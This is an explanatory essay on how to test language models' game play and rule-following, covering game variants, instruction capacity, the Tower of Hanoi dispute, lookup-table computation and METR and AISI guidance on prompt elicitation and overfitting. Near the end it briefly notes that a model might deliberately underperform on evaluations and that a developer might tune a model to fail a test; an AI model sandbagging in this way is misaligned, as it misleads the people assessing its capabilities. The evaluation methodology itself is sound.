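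King (2023), in *GPT-4 is bad at strategic thinking*, describes an informal test of GPT-4 on an improvised chess variant in which a player wins by getting any piece to the back rank. GPT-4 did nothing to stop King from moving a queen there as soon as a gap appeared. King concluded that GPT-4 had learned some chess but couldn't apply it to a new objective. This was one person's trial, and the post includes no record of the game. GPT-4 also failed at Hex and Connect Four, which are established games, so its failure at the variant may have had little to do with the new rule.

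### Enlarge the board

The old table has no entries for positions on a larger board, but general ideas such as blocking and forking still apply. A larger board is therefore a good test of whether a model has learned those ideas from the prompt.

The tester has to choose the new rules carefully. On a four-by-four board, three in a row is too easy because the first player can force a quick win, but requiring four in a row keeps the game a draw with perfect play. This board has at most 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, positions, which a computer can still search completely.

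Sha and colleagues tested the small model Qwen3-8B on ordinary tic-tac-toe and three larger variants. One had 15 squares and 15 winning lines. Another used the 12 corners of two joined cubes, and a player wins by taking all four corners of a rectangle. The third used a five-by-five grid, and a player wins by forming a square with four marks. Letting the model reason before it answered made it substantially more accurate in ordinary tic-tac-toe, but made little difference or made it worse in the three variants.

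This suggests that apparent reasoning in tic-tac-toe may depend on familiarity with the game. But the larger games are also harder, and the answer key for the five-by-five game came from a search only four moves deep, so some of the moves it lists as best may be wrong.

A smaller board isn't always easier. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested how well models can work out what a game's formal rules imply, such as the position after several moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 for ordinary checkers, 0.59 for a version on a small board and 0.44 for one on a tiny board. It scored almost 1.00 with new goals on the ordinary board, as expected, because a new goal doesn't change how the pieces move. A tester who changes the goal should therefore ask for a good move, since a model can follow all the other rules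 without taking the new goal into account.

### Change to a new game

The hardest test uses a game that the model is unlikely to have seen. The tester can make one by keeping the board and choosing eight winning lines at random, where a line is any three of the nine squares. There are 84 possible lines, and so about 44 billion ways to choose eight. Many of these games differ only in the names of the squares, but at least 120,000 are distinct even when the names are ignored. A minimax program can solve each game, and the tester can discard those that the first player wins too easily.

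Lunt (2025), in *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, a post on LessWrong, compared chess, Go on a nine-by-nine board and Connect Four with three invented games, each designed by Lunt to resemble one of them. The players were four OpenAI models, a program that moved at random and a team of five people. Each pair of players met once in each game, for a total of 90 matches. On each turn, the models received the rules, the earlier positions and a list of legal moves, but no strategy. The table shows each player's total for the classic games and for the invented ones, out of a possible 15 points, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

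| Player | Classic games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13 | 14 |
| Humans | 14 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5 | 2 |
| Random moves | 3 | 5 |

GPT-5 did about equally well in the new games and in classics such as chess, and GPT-4.1 did better in the new games. Lunt had predicted that the models would do worse in the new games because they could not have memorised strategies for them. Lunt's explanation for the results is that even GPT-5 had not remembered enough about the classics to gain much from it.

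The points in each column always add up to 45, so the table shows only how the players compare with one another. GPT-5 could have come first even if every model had played the new games badly. The human score is also a weak baseline, since most of the five human players had little or no experience of the classic games and each of them played a game at most once. More than half of the drop in their score comes from one new game, modelled on Connect Four, where they scored one point out of five. Lunt calls the experiment a pilot that can't prove anything definitively, which seems right. Comparing each move with the best one, as Rada and Lisý did, would show whether a model plays a new game as well as an old one.

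### Check whether the model understood the change

A model that fails a changed game may have misunderstood the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added a much simpler question about the change to each task. In the chess task, which swapped the knights and bishops, they asked where those pieces start. GPT-4 always answered correctly, so overlooking the swap can't explain its poor score on the openings. An earlier Claude model got only half of these questions right when it wasn't told to think step by step, so its failure on the openings is much harder to interpret.

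For reversed tic-tac-toe, the tester can show the model a finished board and ask who won, or show two marks in a row and ask what happens if the player adds a third. Asking the model to explain the rules isn't enough, because King found that GPT-4 could explain the games it was losing but didn't seem to understand their goals when it played. If a model answers these questions correctly but still chooses bad moves, confusion about the rule is a less likely explanation.

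The changed game may also be harder than the original. The tester can use the minimax program to match positions from the two games by the number of legal moves, the share of those moves that are good, and how many moves ahead a player has to look. If the model scores lower on the changed game's positions after this matching, that is better evidence that it was relying on the old game.

### Check whether the model already knew the variant

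Success can mislead too, because many variants are in the training data. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4, when prompted to work step by step, scored 60.2 per cent on addition in base 8 and 74.0 per cent in base 16, which programmers use, but 38.6 per cent in base 9 and 56.5 per cent in base 11. Reversed tic-tac-toe is a well-known variant in which the first player can avoid losing by taking the centre and then playing directly opposite the other player's last move. A model trained on descriptions of this strategy can use it without deriving it from the rules.

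A tester can ask the model in a fresh chat, without giving the rules, what it knows about the variant and how to play it. If it answers well, its success in the variant is weak evidence of reasoning. A blank answer is less informative, because a model may use knowledge that it doesn't mention. It is safer to draw random winning lines after the model's release and keep them private until the test is over. Lunt expects the three invented games to end up in training data eventually, and a random generator lets the next tester make new ones with almost no effort.

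## Separate following instructions from choosing moves

A model that fails on every position missing from the prompt may still follow the prompt almost perfectly. Following the prompt is a skill that many models have lacked, because a player can't use a written strategy without knowing which part of it applies. To credit GPT-4 accurately for its success in 2023, a tester has to measure how well it follows instructions separately from how well it chooses moves.

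### Four steps in every move

To play from a table, a model has to read the board, find the matching entry among perhaps hundreds, copy the move and update the board. A mistake in any of these steps can lead to a bad move. If O has just taken square 6 but the model still treats it as empty, the model will look up the wrong position, copy the listed move correctly, and appear to have chosen badly.

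Small error rates add up over a game. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets *t* moves in a row right with probability *p*ᵗ. A model that moves first and is right 97 per cent of the time therefore gets all four of its real choices right with probability

$$0.97^4 \approx 0.885,$$

or in 88.5 per cent of games. To reach even 97 per cent per move, it has to get each of the four steps right about 99.2 per cent of the time. A slip doesn't always cost the game, because many positions have several good moves.

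One good game also proves little. By the same formula, a model that gets only 80 per cent of its moves right will still make four correct choices in a row 41 per cent of the time.

### A dictionary and a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured execution alone by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. This is very close to playing a game from a table, since the model has to find an entry, use it and keep track of the result, but never has to decide what to do.

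All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Models did much better when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them. So a tester can't assume that a model that handles each step well on its own will also handle both together.

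The models' accuracy also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the conversation contained, the more mistakes the models made later, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. Larger models showed it too, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. So if a tic-tac-toe game continues after a bad move, that move may partly cause the later mistakes. It helps to count first errors separately, or to start a new chat for each position.

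Reasoning also made much longer tasks possible. The team measured the longest list of words that each model could add up in a single answer with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, managed no more than six.

### How many rules a model can follow

Tests with many simultaneous instructions make long prompts look much less promising. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several of them. In IFScale, models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report, and the best of 20 models included only 68 per cent when given all 500. In a 2026 test with 10 to 160 rules, five models almost always broke at least one rule once there were 80. *AGENTIF* (2025) used instructions from real applications, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 requirements, and concluded that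 models rarely follow overly long instructions perfectly. The tic-tac-toe prompt was reportedly more than twice as long as the *AGENTIF* average.

However, these tests are harder in one way than playing from a lookup table, where a player needs only one entry per move. In the tests, every instruction applies to the same answer, so a model that follows each of 80 rules 95 per cent of the time will follow all of them in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers.

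The instructions also differ in difficulty. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that, when given a single instruction, GPT-4o always included a title but wrote the requested number of sentences only 73 per cent of the time. Ten instructions like the second are much harder to follow than ten like the first.

Kutomanov avoided this problem by making all the rules alike. Each rule told GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, and a program checked every replacement. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules before its accuracy fell below 95 per cent. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19.

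Lomont's 96-entry table for both roles would exceed this limit, but the comparison is rough. GPT-4o mini had to make over 200 replacements in an average answer, whereas a tic-tac-toe player looks up one move at a time. But a board is harder to recognise than a word, especially if the board is rotated.

### Procedures that people wrote for models

Following a procedure in the prompt is harder than using a table, and is better evidence of skill. In April 2024, VictorTaelin's *A::B Prompting Challenge* offered $10,000 for a prompt that could get a model to solve a small puzzle. The puzzle is a row of tokens, each `A#`, `#A`, `B#` or `#B`. When the # signs of two neighbours face each other, the two tokens disappear if their letters match and swap places if they don't. For example, `A# B# #A` becomes `A# #A B#` and then just `B#`. The model has to continue until no rule applies.

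The prompt could contain anything that fitted into 8,000 tokens, and the model could write up to 32,000 tokens of working. It could not run code or receive extra training. For a prompt to win, the model had to use it to solve 45 of 50 random puzzles, each 12 tokens long. These puzzles take six steps on average, but some could take up to 24. At 97 per cent accuracy per step, a model would solve 83 per cent of the six-step puzzles and only 48 per cent of the 24-step ones, so passing required higher accuracy per step.

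VictorTaelin believed that models of this type could never carry out long symbolic manipulations, but chose 12 tokens to make a solution possible. A participant called Bob won the prize. A second contest, for the cheapest working prompt, used 12 puzzles. One entrant reported that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 11 of them.

There are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, possible puzzles of this size, too many for an 8,000-token prompt to list the answers, so GPT-4 must have carried out the procedure. (An earlier seven-token example had only 16,384 possible puzzles, and VictorTaelin remarked that a prompt could contain all their solutions, although 8,000 tokens would be far too few.) This makes the result better evidence than the tic-tac-toe conversation, even though the two prompts may have been about equally long. It doesn't show that GPT-4 could have devised the method, because a person wrote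 it.

*GPT-4 Multiplication Competition*, a LessWrong post from April 2023, asked for the shortest prompt that would get GPT-4 to multiply six-digit numbers with over 75 per cent accuracy. GPT-4 could explain efficient methods of multiplication and write code for them, but it needed help to apply them itself. One commenter's prompt seemed to work, but a shortened version failed. Another commenter's prompt, half as long as the original poster's, worked most of the time in Bing Chat, Microsoft's chat service. Nobody seems to have run enough trials to settle the contest. Asking for the shortest prompt was still a good idea, because the shortest prompt that works shows how much help a model needs to apply a method it can already describe.

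### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on this puzzle, with 25 attempts at each size. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain number of disks. Claude's accuracy began to drop at about eight disks, where the shortest solution takes 255 moves.

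The researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Performance didn't improve, and the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The same thing happened with a checker-jumping puzzle. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had trouble following logical steps as well as finding a solution.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test confused reasoning with writing out every move. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. Some models also stopped early and wrote that this was to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded with very high accuracy, but there were too few trials for a firm result. Lawsen also pointed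 out that another puzzle in the study had no solution at the larger sizes, a flaw that *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises.

The length limit can't directly explain failures at eight disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this in a revised version and argues that models stop well before the real limit. Stopping early may explain the answers that were cut short, but not the wrong moves. At 99 per cent accuracy per move, a model would get all 255 moves right only 8 per cent of the time, so occasional errors could cause much of the collapse.

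Writing the program shows that a model knows the algorithm, which is in many textbooks, but a computer then runs the program. The original test required the model to carry out the algorithm itself. If the models already knew the algorithm, it is not surprising that putting it in the prompt made no difference. Sinha and colleagues interpret the result as models starting out correctly and then making mistakes in execution.

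The GPT-4 case is nearly the reverse, because GPT-4 carried out a strategy that it apparently couldn't come up with itself. A tester therefore can't infer either skill from the other.

### Execution in 2026

Many recent models still have trouble following long procedures. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models complete lists of simple arithmetic steps, each of which used earlier results. On average, the models' first answers were right 63 per cent of the time with five steps and 20 per cent of the time with 95 steps. Accuracy fell further when a step needed a result from several steps earlier. Many failures were missing answers or skipped steps rather than arithmetic errors.

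The models behind these averages differ widely. If every model had the same constant error rate, 63 per cent at five steps would mean about 91 per cent accuracy per step, and almost no correct answers at 95 steps. The 20 per cent of answers still correct at 95 steps must therefore come mostly from better models or easier procedures, so the formula *p*ᵗ predicts a group average poorly.

Even large models such as Kimi-K2.5, which has over a trillion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored more than 55 percentage points lower on the longest procedures than on the shortest. Yet *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b can carry out all 64 rounds of MD5, a standard procedure for turning a message into a short fingerprint, when software tools do the calculations. The model called the tools in the right order and passed four numbers from one round to the next.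 Each round depends on the one before, so a single wrong value spoils the result.

The difference probably comes from whether the model has to do the arithmetic itself. Playing from a table is more like the MD5 task, since the model mostly has to copy information accurately. *LEAD* (2026) also gave models the strategy in advance and found that they had to break long tasks into parts to carry them out reliably. A tic-tac-toe tester can break up the game for the model by asking about one position at a time.

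No published tests of this kind seem to exist for the strongest closed models of late 2026. GPT-5 could already look up and add over 2,000 numbers in 2025, so its successors are unlikely to have much trouble looking up moves in a tic-tac-toe table.

### A universal computer made from a table

A model that can follow a table without error can do far more than play tic-tac-toe. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) showed that one table is enough to make a language model simulate any computer program.

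Schuurmans and colleagues started with a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on a long tape, following a fixed table of instructions. Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can run any program written on the tape in the right code. Their machine was universal and had only 15 internal states and two tape symbols.

They translated this machine into a Lag system, which works on a string of symbols. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols, looks up the rule for that pair, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. If every rule outputs the first symbol of the pair, ABCD becomes BCDA, then CDAB, and so on. Every symbol eventually reaches the front, where other rules can change it. Each symbol in their system records what is on one square of the tape, whether the machine is there and,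 if so, which state it is in. The symbol also includes a marker that helps to move the machine.

The translation needs 2,027 rules for 262 symbols. Sixteen rules output two symbols instead of one, which lets the string grow when the program needs more memory. The method is slow. With a string of ten symbols, moving left once takes 20 steps and moving right once typically takes 840.

Schuurmans and colleagues put all the rules in a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. On each step, the model received this prompt and the next two symbols, and its output went to the end of the string. With randomness turned off, the same input always gives the same output, so they only had to check each rule once. Gemini got all 2,027 right. The chance of success per step was therefore 1, so the chance of completing t steps without an error was 1ᵗ, which is 1 for a program of any length.

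Someone could now write a perfect tic-tac-toe program in the right code, put it in the string, and have Gemini play by following the rules. If they replaced it with a tax program, the same model with the same prompt would calculate taxes instead. Gemini wouldn't need to know anything about either task, so a model's success in executing a complete table is almost no evidence of its ability at the task in the table.

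The result does provide some evidence about Gemini's ability to look things up. Gemini made no mistakes with a table that had more entries than the 1,332 choices a second player can face in tic-tac-toe.

In a follow-up, *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the table to 1,857 rules and got the same result with Llama 4, whose trained network anyone can download. They also got it with untrained networks. For these, they trained two other networks, one to translate the symbols into inputs and one to translate the outputs back, until every rule gave the right result.

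An untrained network has not learned to play tic-tac-toe, yet with these translators it could run a program that plays perfectly. One can object that the translators learned the rules and are responsible for the perfect play. The critic's objection to the tic-tac-toe prompt is similar.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program, a property they call programmability, but doesn't increase what it can compute in principle. On this view, we learn little from finding some prompt that makes GPT-4 play tic-tac-toe. How simple the prompt can be matters much more, because a model that needs only the rules is far more programmable than one that needs 4,000 words.

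### What a fixed prompt cannot do

There are limits to what a prompt can make a model do, although universality might suggest otherwise. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study prompts made of ordinary text, without any change to the model. They prove that for some sets of questions, every transformer has at least one set of answers that no single prompt of reasonable length can make it give.

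If the prompt is much shorter than the answer, its influence fades as the answer gets longer. There are also fewer short prompts than possible long answers, so no short prompt can produce some of those answers. This limit doesn't matter in tic-tac-toe. A complete policy for the first player takes 441 bits, which would in principle fit into 27 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, although no real model would decode such a prompt.

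Very long prompts have the opposite problem, because the question becomes a tiny part of the text. Yu and colleagues prove that a sufficiently long prompt makes a transformer give nearly the same answer to all questions of the same length that end in the same token. The proof assumes that the answer is longer than the question, and the prompt length required depends on the model, so the result doesn't directly apply to a single tic-tac-toe move. It still suggests checking whether the model often gives the same move for different boards.

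These limits don't contradict the work on universal computation. Gemini's prompt contained the rules of a general machine, and the program was in the string. Gemini also only had to give a very short answer each time, whereas Yu and colleagues consider long answers to a single question.

### Score each step

To separate following from choosing, the tester can number the table's entries in random order and run five short tests.

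| Skill | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the board | A position | The contents of all nine squares |
| Find the entry | The position and the full table | The number of the matching entry |
| Use the entry | The position and only its entry | The move in the entry, rotated or reflected if necessary |
| Choose without an entry | The position and a table without its entry or equivalents | Any move that minimax accepts |
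| Update the board | A position and a move | The new position |

Shuffling the entries matters because models often find information more easily at the beginning or end of a long text than in the middle. Checking the answers with a program is also better than asking another model to judge them. Kutomanov describes a study of answers to ten instructions in which a judge model put the success rate at 65.7 per cent, while a program put it at 21.3 per cent.

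The tester can then see how the separate skills produce the overall score. Let *C* be the prompt's coverage, *f* the chance that the model finds the right entry when there is one, and *g* the chance that it then gives the right move. If it doesn't find the entry, it may still choose correctly with probability *h*. Let *n* be its chance of choosing correctly when the table has no entry. If the table contains no mistakes, the expected score is

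$$C\,[fg + (1-f)h] + (1-C)\,n.$$

In the invented example below, the table covers 80 per cent of the test positions.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the right entry (*f*) | 98% | 70% |
| Correct move given the entry (*g*) | 99% | 99% |
| Correct move after missing the entry (*h*) | 40% | 55% |
| Correct move with no entry (*n*) | 40% | 90% |
| Overall score | 86% | 87% |

The overall scores are almost the same, but the models have very different skills. Model P follows the table well but does no better than chance without it, assuming a random move is correct 40 per cent of the time. Model Q plays well without the table but often fails to find the right entry in it. It does worse when it misses an entry than when no entry exists, perhaps because it copies a move from the wrong entry. A shorter prompt would probably help Model Q and hurt Model P.

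Asking for the entry number can change how a model plays, so the tester should also run the test without this request. A model may name the right entry but get its move in some other way. Planting a wrong move in the entry can show whether the entry affects the choice.

Finally, the tester can compare these results with those from whole games in which the model has to keep track of the board itself. If the model does well on single positions but badly in whole games, showing it the current board on every turn may be enough to correct this.

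## Account for the search that produced the prompt

The tests so far start from a finished prompt, but few people write a prompt that works on the first attempt. If the writer kept revising the prompt until the model stopped losing, the final games are weak evidence of how the model will do in others. Outsiders don't know how many drafts came before the 2023 conversation. A tester who writes a new prompt can count the drafts and keep them from inflating the result.

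### How revisions fill a prompt with answers

Suppose a writer starts with a prompt that contains only the rules and has the model play second. X opens in a corner, and the model replies on a side and loses. The writer adds, "If X opens in a corner, take the centre." In the next game the model takes the centre, X takes the opposite corner, and the model takes a third corner and loses to a fork. The writer adds, "If X holds opposite corners and you hold the centre, take a side." Both additions are sensible, but each gives the model the answer to a position it has just got wrong. If the writer then plays the same openings again, the model can do better without being any better at choosing moves.

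In tic-tac-toe, a writer who keeps patching the prompt this way will soon cover the whole game. Lomont's smallest table for the second player has 74 entries, so 74 well-chosen patches would complete it. Against a program that always makes the same move in the same position, the second player has at most four choices in a game, so four correct patches are enough if the model follows them. The writer could then repeat that same game a thousand times and report a thousand games without a loss.

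To see whether this is happening, the tester can recalculate the prompt-only baseline after every revision. If the model's score and the baseline rise together, the patches are probably just adding answers. If a patch about blocking in the top row also helps the model block on the diagonals, the model's score will rise faster than the baseline, and the model deserves some credit for that.

### The luckiest of thirty prompts

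Repeated attempts can inflate a score even if none of the drafts contains an answer. Suppose a writer tries 30 prompts on the same 20 positions, and the model's true accuracy is 50 per cent with every one of them. The chance that a given prompt scores 15 or more is

$$\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\frac{1}{2^{20}} = \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.0207,$$

or about one in 48. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one of the 30 prompts does this well is

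$$1-(1-0.0207)^{30} \approx 0.47.$$

The best of the 30 prompts will score about 14.5 on average, so a writer who reports only that one will typically claim an accuracy of over 70 per cent. The effect is smaller with real drafts, because they resemble one another and tend to fail in the same positions. Testing more positions also reduces the effect. With 100 of them, the best prompt would average about 60 per cent.

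Picking one conversation out of many has the same effect. If a model plays 20 per cent of its games without a mistake, it has an 89 per cent chance of playing at least one of ten games without a mistake.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It occurs whenever people compare several prompts on a set of examples and then report the winning prompt's score on the same set. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this happens even when no one trains the model.

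Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rough formula for how large a gain luck can produce. If a writer tries *k* new prompts on *n* tasks, and none is really better than the original, the best will still appear better by about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k},$$

where σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the new prompt's score and the original's. They tested GEPA and SkillOpt, two programs that improve prompts automatically. With DeepSeek V4 Flash on mathematics problems, SkillOpt tried 20 edits on 50 problems and gained 6 points. The formula gives about 8 points for luck alone, and on new problems the gain shrank to 0.4. GEPA also gained 6 points, on a slightly different score, but it had compared only three candidates on 100 problems. Luck would explain about 3.4 points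 there, and a gain of 4.4 points remained on new problems.

They don't recommend the formula as a pass mark. With another model, SkillOpt gained almost 16 points on the questions used to select edits to the prompt and lost 3 on new ones. Even a large gain therefore needs a check on new questions.

### Revise on some positions and test on others

The remedy is to revise the prompt on one set of positions, freeze it, and test it once on another set. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* divides the work into three stages. The prompt writer experiments freely on 10 to 20 per cent of the examples, compares a fixed list of candidate prompts on another 40 to 60 per cent, and tests the best one on the remaining 20 to 30 per cent.

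The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, gives similar advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It calls tuning on the data behind the reported score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and the rest for the final test, though it says absolute numbers matter more than percentages.

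For tic-tac-toe, it makes sense to reverse those proportions. The game has only 593 essentially different positions with a choice of moves, and a writer who tunes the prompt on three-quarters of them may put most of the game in it. Using about 150 positions for development would leave more than 400 for the test. As before, all rotations and reflections of a position belong in the same set. The final test should use single positions, since whole games could reach development positions.

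Very small development sets are poor at separating good prompts from bad ones. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sets of prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by 8.3 percentage points on 120 new ones. Some gains do carry over to new tasks. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a program tuned a prompt using 24 validation tasks. The tuned prompt raised the average score from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks that shared no topic with the earlier ones, although the gain had been larger on the 24.

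A writer who looks at the test results and then revises the prompt has turned the test positions into development positions, and needs new test positions. The same is true of a writer who tests several frozen prompts and reports the best. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) shows the effect of picking the best prompt this way in 12 runs of a prompt-writing program. The best prompt on the test data seemed to beat the one the program had chosen by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the advantage was −0.001 after a correction for the selection.

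### METR's three kinds of failure

Even with separate test positions, the evaluator still has to decide which repairs to a prompt are fair. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines on this in March 2024. They are for AI agents that use tools and work on long tasks, but most of the advice also applies to a game. Under these guidelines, the evaluator first tries to get good results from the model, then sorts the remaining failures into three kinds.

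Spurious failures have little to do with the model's ability, and a simple fix resolves them on almost every task. METR's examples include ethical refusals and a bug that cuts off the instructions. The evaluator should correct for these failures even during the final test, by rerunning the task, fixing the error and continuing, or counting the run as a success.

Real failures, such as poor reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. The evaluator should make an honest effort to reduce them on the development tasks but must not correct any that appear in the test.

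A tradeoff is easy to fix for one task, but the fix may do harm elsewhere. For example, an agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens. The evaluator can repair tradeoffs during the test, or work on them during development and count any that remain as real failures.

METR also applies this distinction to missing knowledge. A failure is spurious if the model lacks a few generally useful facts or pieces of advice that a standard text in every prompt would supply, and real if the model needs hints specific to particular tasks. The table shows how this applies to lines that a tic-tac-toe prompt might contain.

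| Line in the prompt | Problem it addresses | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| "Reply with one number and nothing else." | The software can't read the answer. | Spurious |
| "Choose the move yourself." | The model asks the user to decide. | Spurious |
| "The squares are numbered 1 to 9, row by row." | The model misunderstands the notation. | Spurious |
| "Write out all eight lines before every move." | The model overlooks threats. | Tradeoff, since this could use up the token limit in a larger game |
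| "Block if your opponent has two in a line." | The model doesn't defend. | Real |
| "If X holds opposite corners and you hold the centre, take a side." | The model loses to a fork. | Real |
| "X on 1 and 5, O on 6 and 9: take 3." | The model misses the move. | Real |

METR expects the fix for a spurious failure to work on nearly all other tasks. A defender of the 2023 prompt could argue that an exhaustive prompt is a standard text too, because the user includes all of it for every position, but a tic-tac-toe table is useless in Connect Four. The advice to block comes closer because it would help in several games, but it would do nothing for most of the tasks in METR's tests, which range from web research to breaking ciphers.

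Another of METR's criteria helps classify borderline lines in the prompt. An attentive person without special knowledge should be able to notice and correct a spurious failure. Someone who has never played tic-tac-toe can see that the model wrote a paragraph instead of a number, but not that its corner move loses to a fork. This is similar to the test for format help, which is whether someone who doesn't know the strategy could have written the line.

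METR doesn't forbid the writer to add strategy during development. If the writer adds Newell and Simon's rules to the prompt at that stage and the model plays well on fresh positions, the score fairly measures what the model can do with those rules. But the writer may not add an entry after a loss in the final test. If GPT-4 loses because it can't find the right entry in a long prompt, that is a real failure, since METR lists trouble with using earlier information as one. The failure would be spurious if the chat had exceeded the model's token limit and the software had dropped the instructions without warning.

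### Signs that the prompt fits only its own examples

According to METR, the main warning sign of overfitting is a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks, especially if the model also fails in different ways on the two sets. In tic-tac-toe, the model might block every threat in the development positions but miss equally simple ones in the test positions. METR also suggests testing a less tuned version. If an earlier draft of the prompt does better on the test positions, the later patches have hurt performance.

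Large differences between runs of the same task are also suspicious. So are successes on very hard tasks, which may be lucky guesses. Failures on easy tasks may mean that the evaluator hasn't yet found a good way to prompt the model. If a model playing tic-tac-toe blocks a fork but misses a win in one move, the block may have been a lucky guess, or the prompt may be poor.

METR worries that evaluators might discard or rerun games to lower a score, since a low score can make a model look safe. Someone who wants to show that a model can play is tempted instead to call every loss a glitch and rerun it. METR has a stricter rule for suspicious successes, which evaluators may rerun only if there is a clear bug or the task turns out to be easier than intended. A tester with a favourite prompt could adopt a similar rule for losses.

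When METR published the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation with them or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". METR's *autonomy evals guide*, which collects these materials, was still marked version 0.1 in November 2025, and there seems to be no later version.

METR tried out the categories later in 2024, in its preliminary evaluation of GPT-4o. People reviewed 152 failed runs and classed 51 per cent of the failures as spurious, 45 per cent as real and 4 per cent as tradeoffs. Researchers then took ten failed runs in which the model had jumped to an unsupported conclusion. They returned each run to the point of the error, sampled new actions until one avoided it, and let the run continue. Four of the ten then succeeded.

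This shows that some failures of this type could be fixed, but ten runs are too few to say how many. Using the method in a game would also require care, because a tester who resamples until the model makes a good move is choosing the move. METR's researchers rejected only one kind of bad reasoning.

### When too little effort is the greater danger

A tester can also try too few prompts and wrongly conclude that a model lacks a skill. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, cites a 2023 finding that small changes in prompt format could change the accuracy of some open models by up to 76 percentage points. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) reports that the ranking of models also changed after a program improved their prompts. Its experiments used only two improvement methods, did not repeat runs, and left out recent reasoning models, so the size of the effect today is unclear.

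Underestimates matter most when the question is whether someone could use a model to do harm. METR notes that users of a popular model will try many approaches, and that people who steal a model or download an open one can train it further. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail a particular test. In its companion protocol, METR therefore asks whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the result. Even then, METR has evaluators work on one set of tasks and score the model on a separate, non-public set.

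*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) approach to elicitation. It reports research in which elicitation improved models about as much as five to 20 times more training compute would have. AISI's checklist covers much of what a tic-tac-toe tester needs, including a suitable baseline, a pilot study and precautions against test data leaking into development. AISI also wants its researchers to fix glaring failures, use suitable tools and try every prompting technique that might help. They share negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts.

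The best score from such a search is an upper limit on what users can achieve only if the testers are at least as skilled and persistent as those users. A hundred full-time specialists may well outdo a few isolated criminals, but probably not everyone who works on an open model over several years. As public methods improve, the testers have to repeat the search. They also have to consider whether the model might deliberately underperform, since a better prompt may not change that. Fine-tuning has sometimes revealed skills that prompting missed.

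A long prompt can be relevant to risk even if the model would fail without it, because a malicious user may only need the model to work with that prompt. But someone has to write the prompt, and AISI points out that malicious users differ in expertise, including their ability to write good prompts and judge the answers. If only an expert could write the prompt, its success shows only what experts can do with the model. How much effort a tester should put into prompting the model therefore depends on which of the five claims they are testing.

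### Limits on the prompt

Limiting the prompt before anyone starts writing also restrains the search. People who set up questions on Manifold, a prediction market where users bet play money, have tried several kinds of limit. Manifold's *Can LLM generate a Lonpos puzzle solution before the end of 2025?* concerned a puzzle in which the player fits pieces made of beads into a pyramid. The prompt had to be shorter than 300 words and could not list the shape of every piece, describe the board in detail or ask the model to write a program that searches for the answer. The creator wanted something like an explanation for a child, with a short description and a picture. The model also had to be able to produce at least ten solutions on request, to rule out a single answer copied from the internet.

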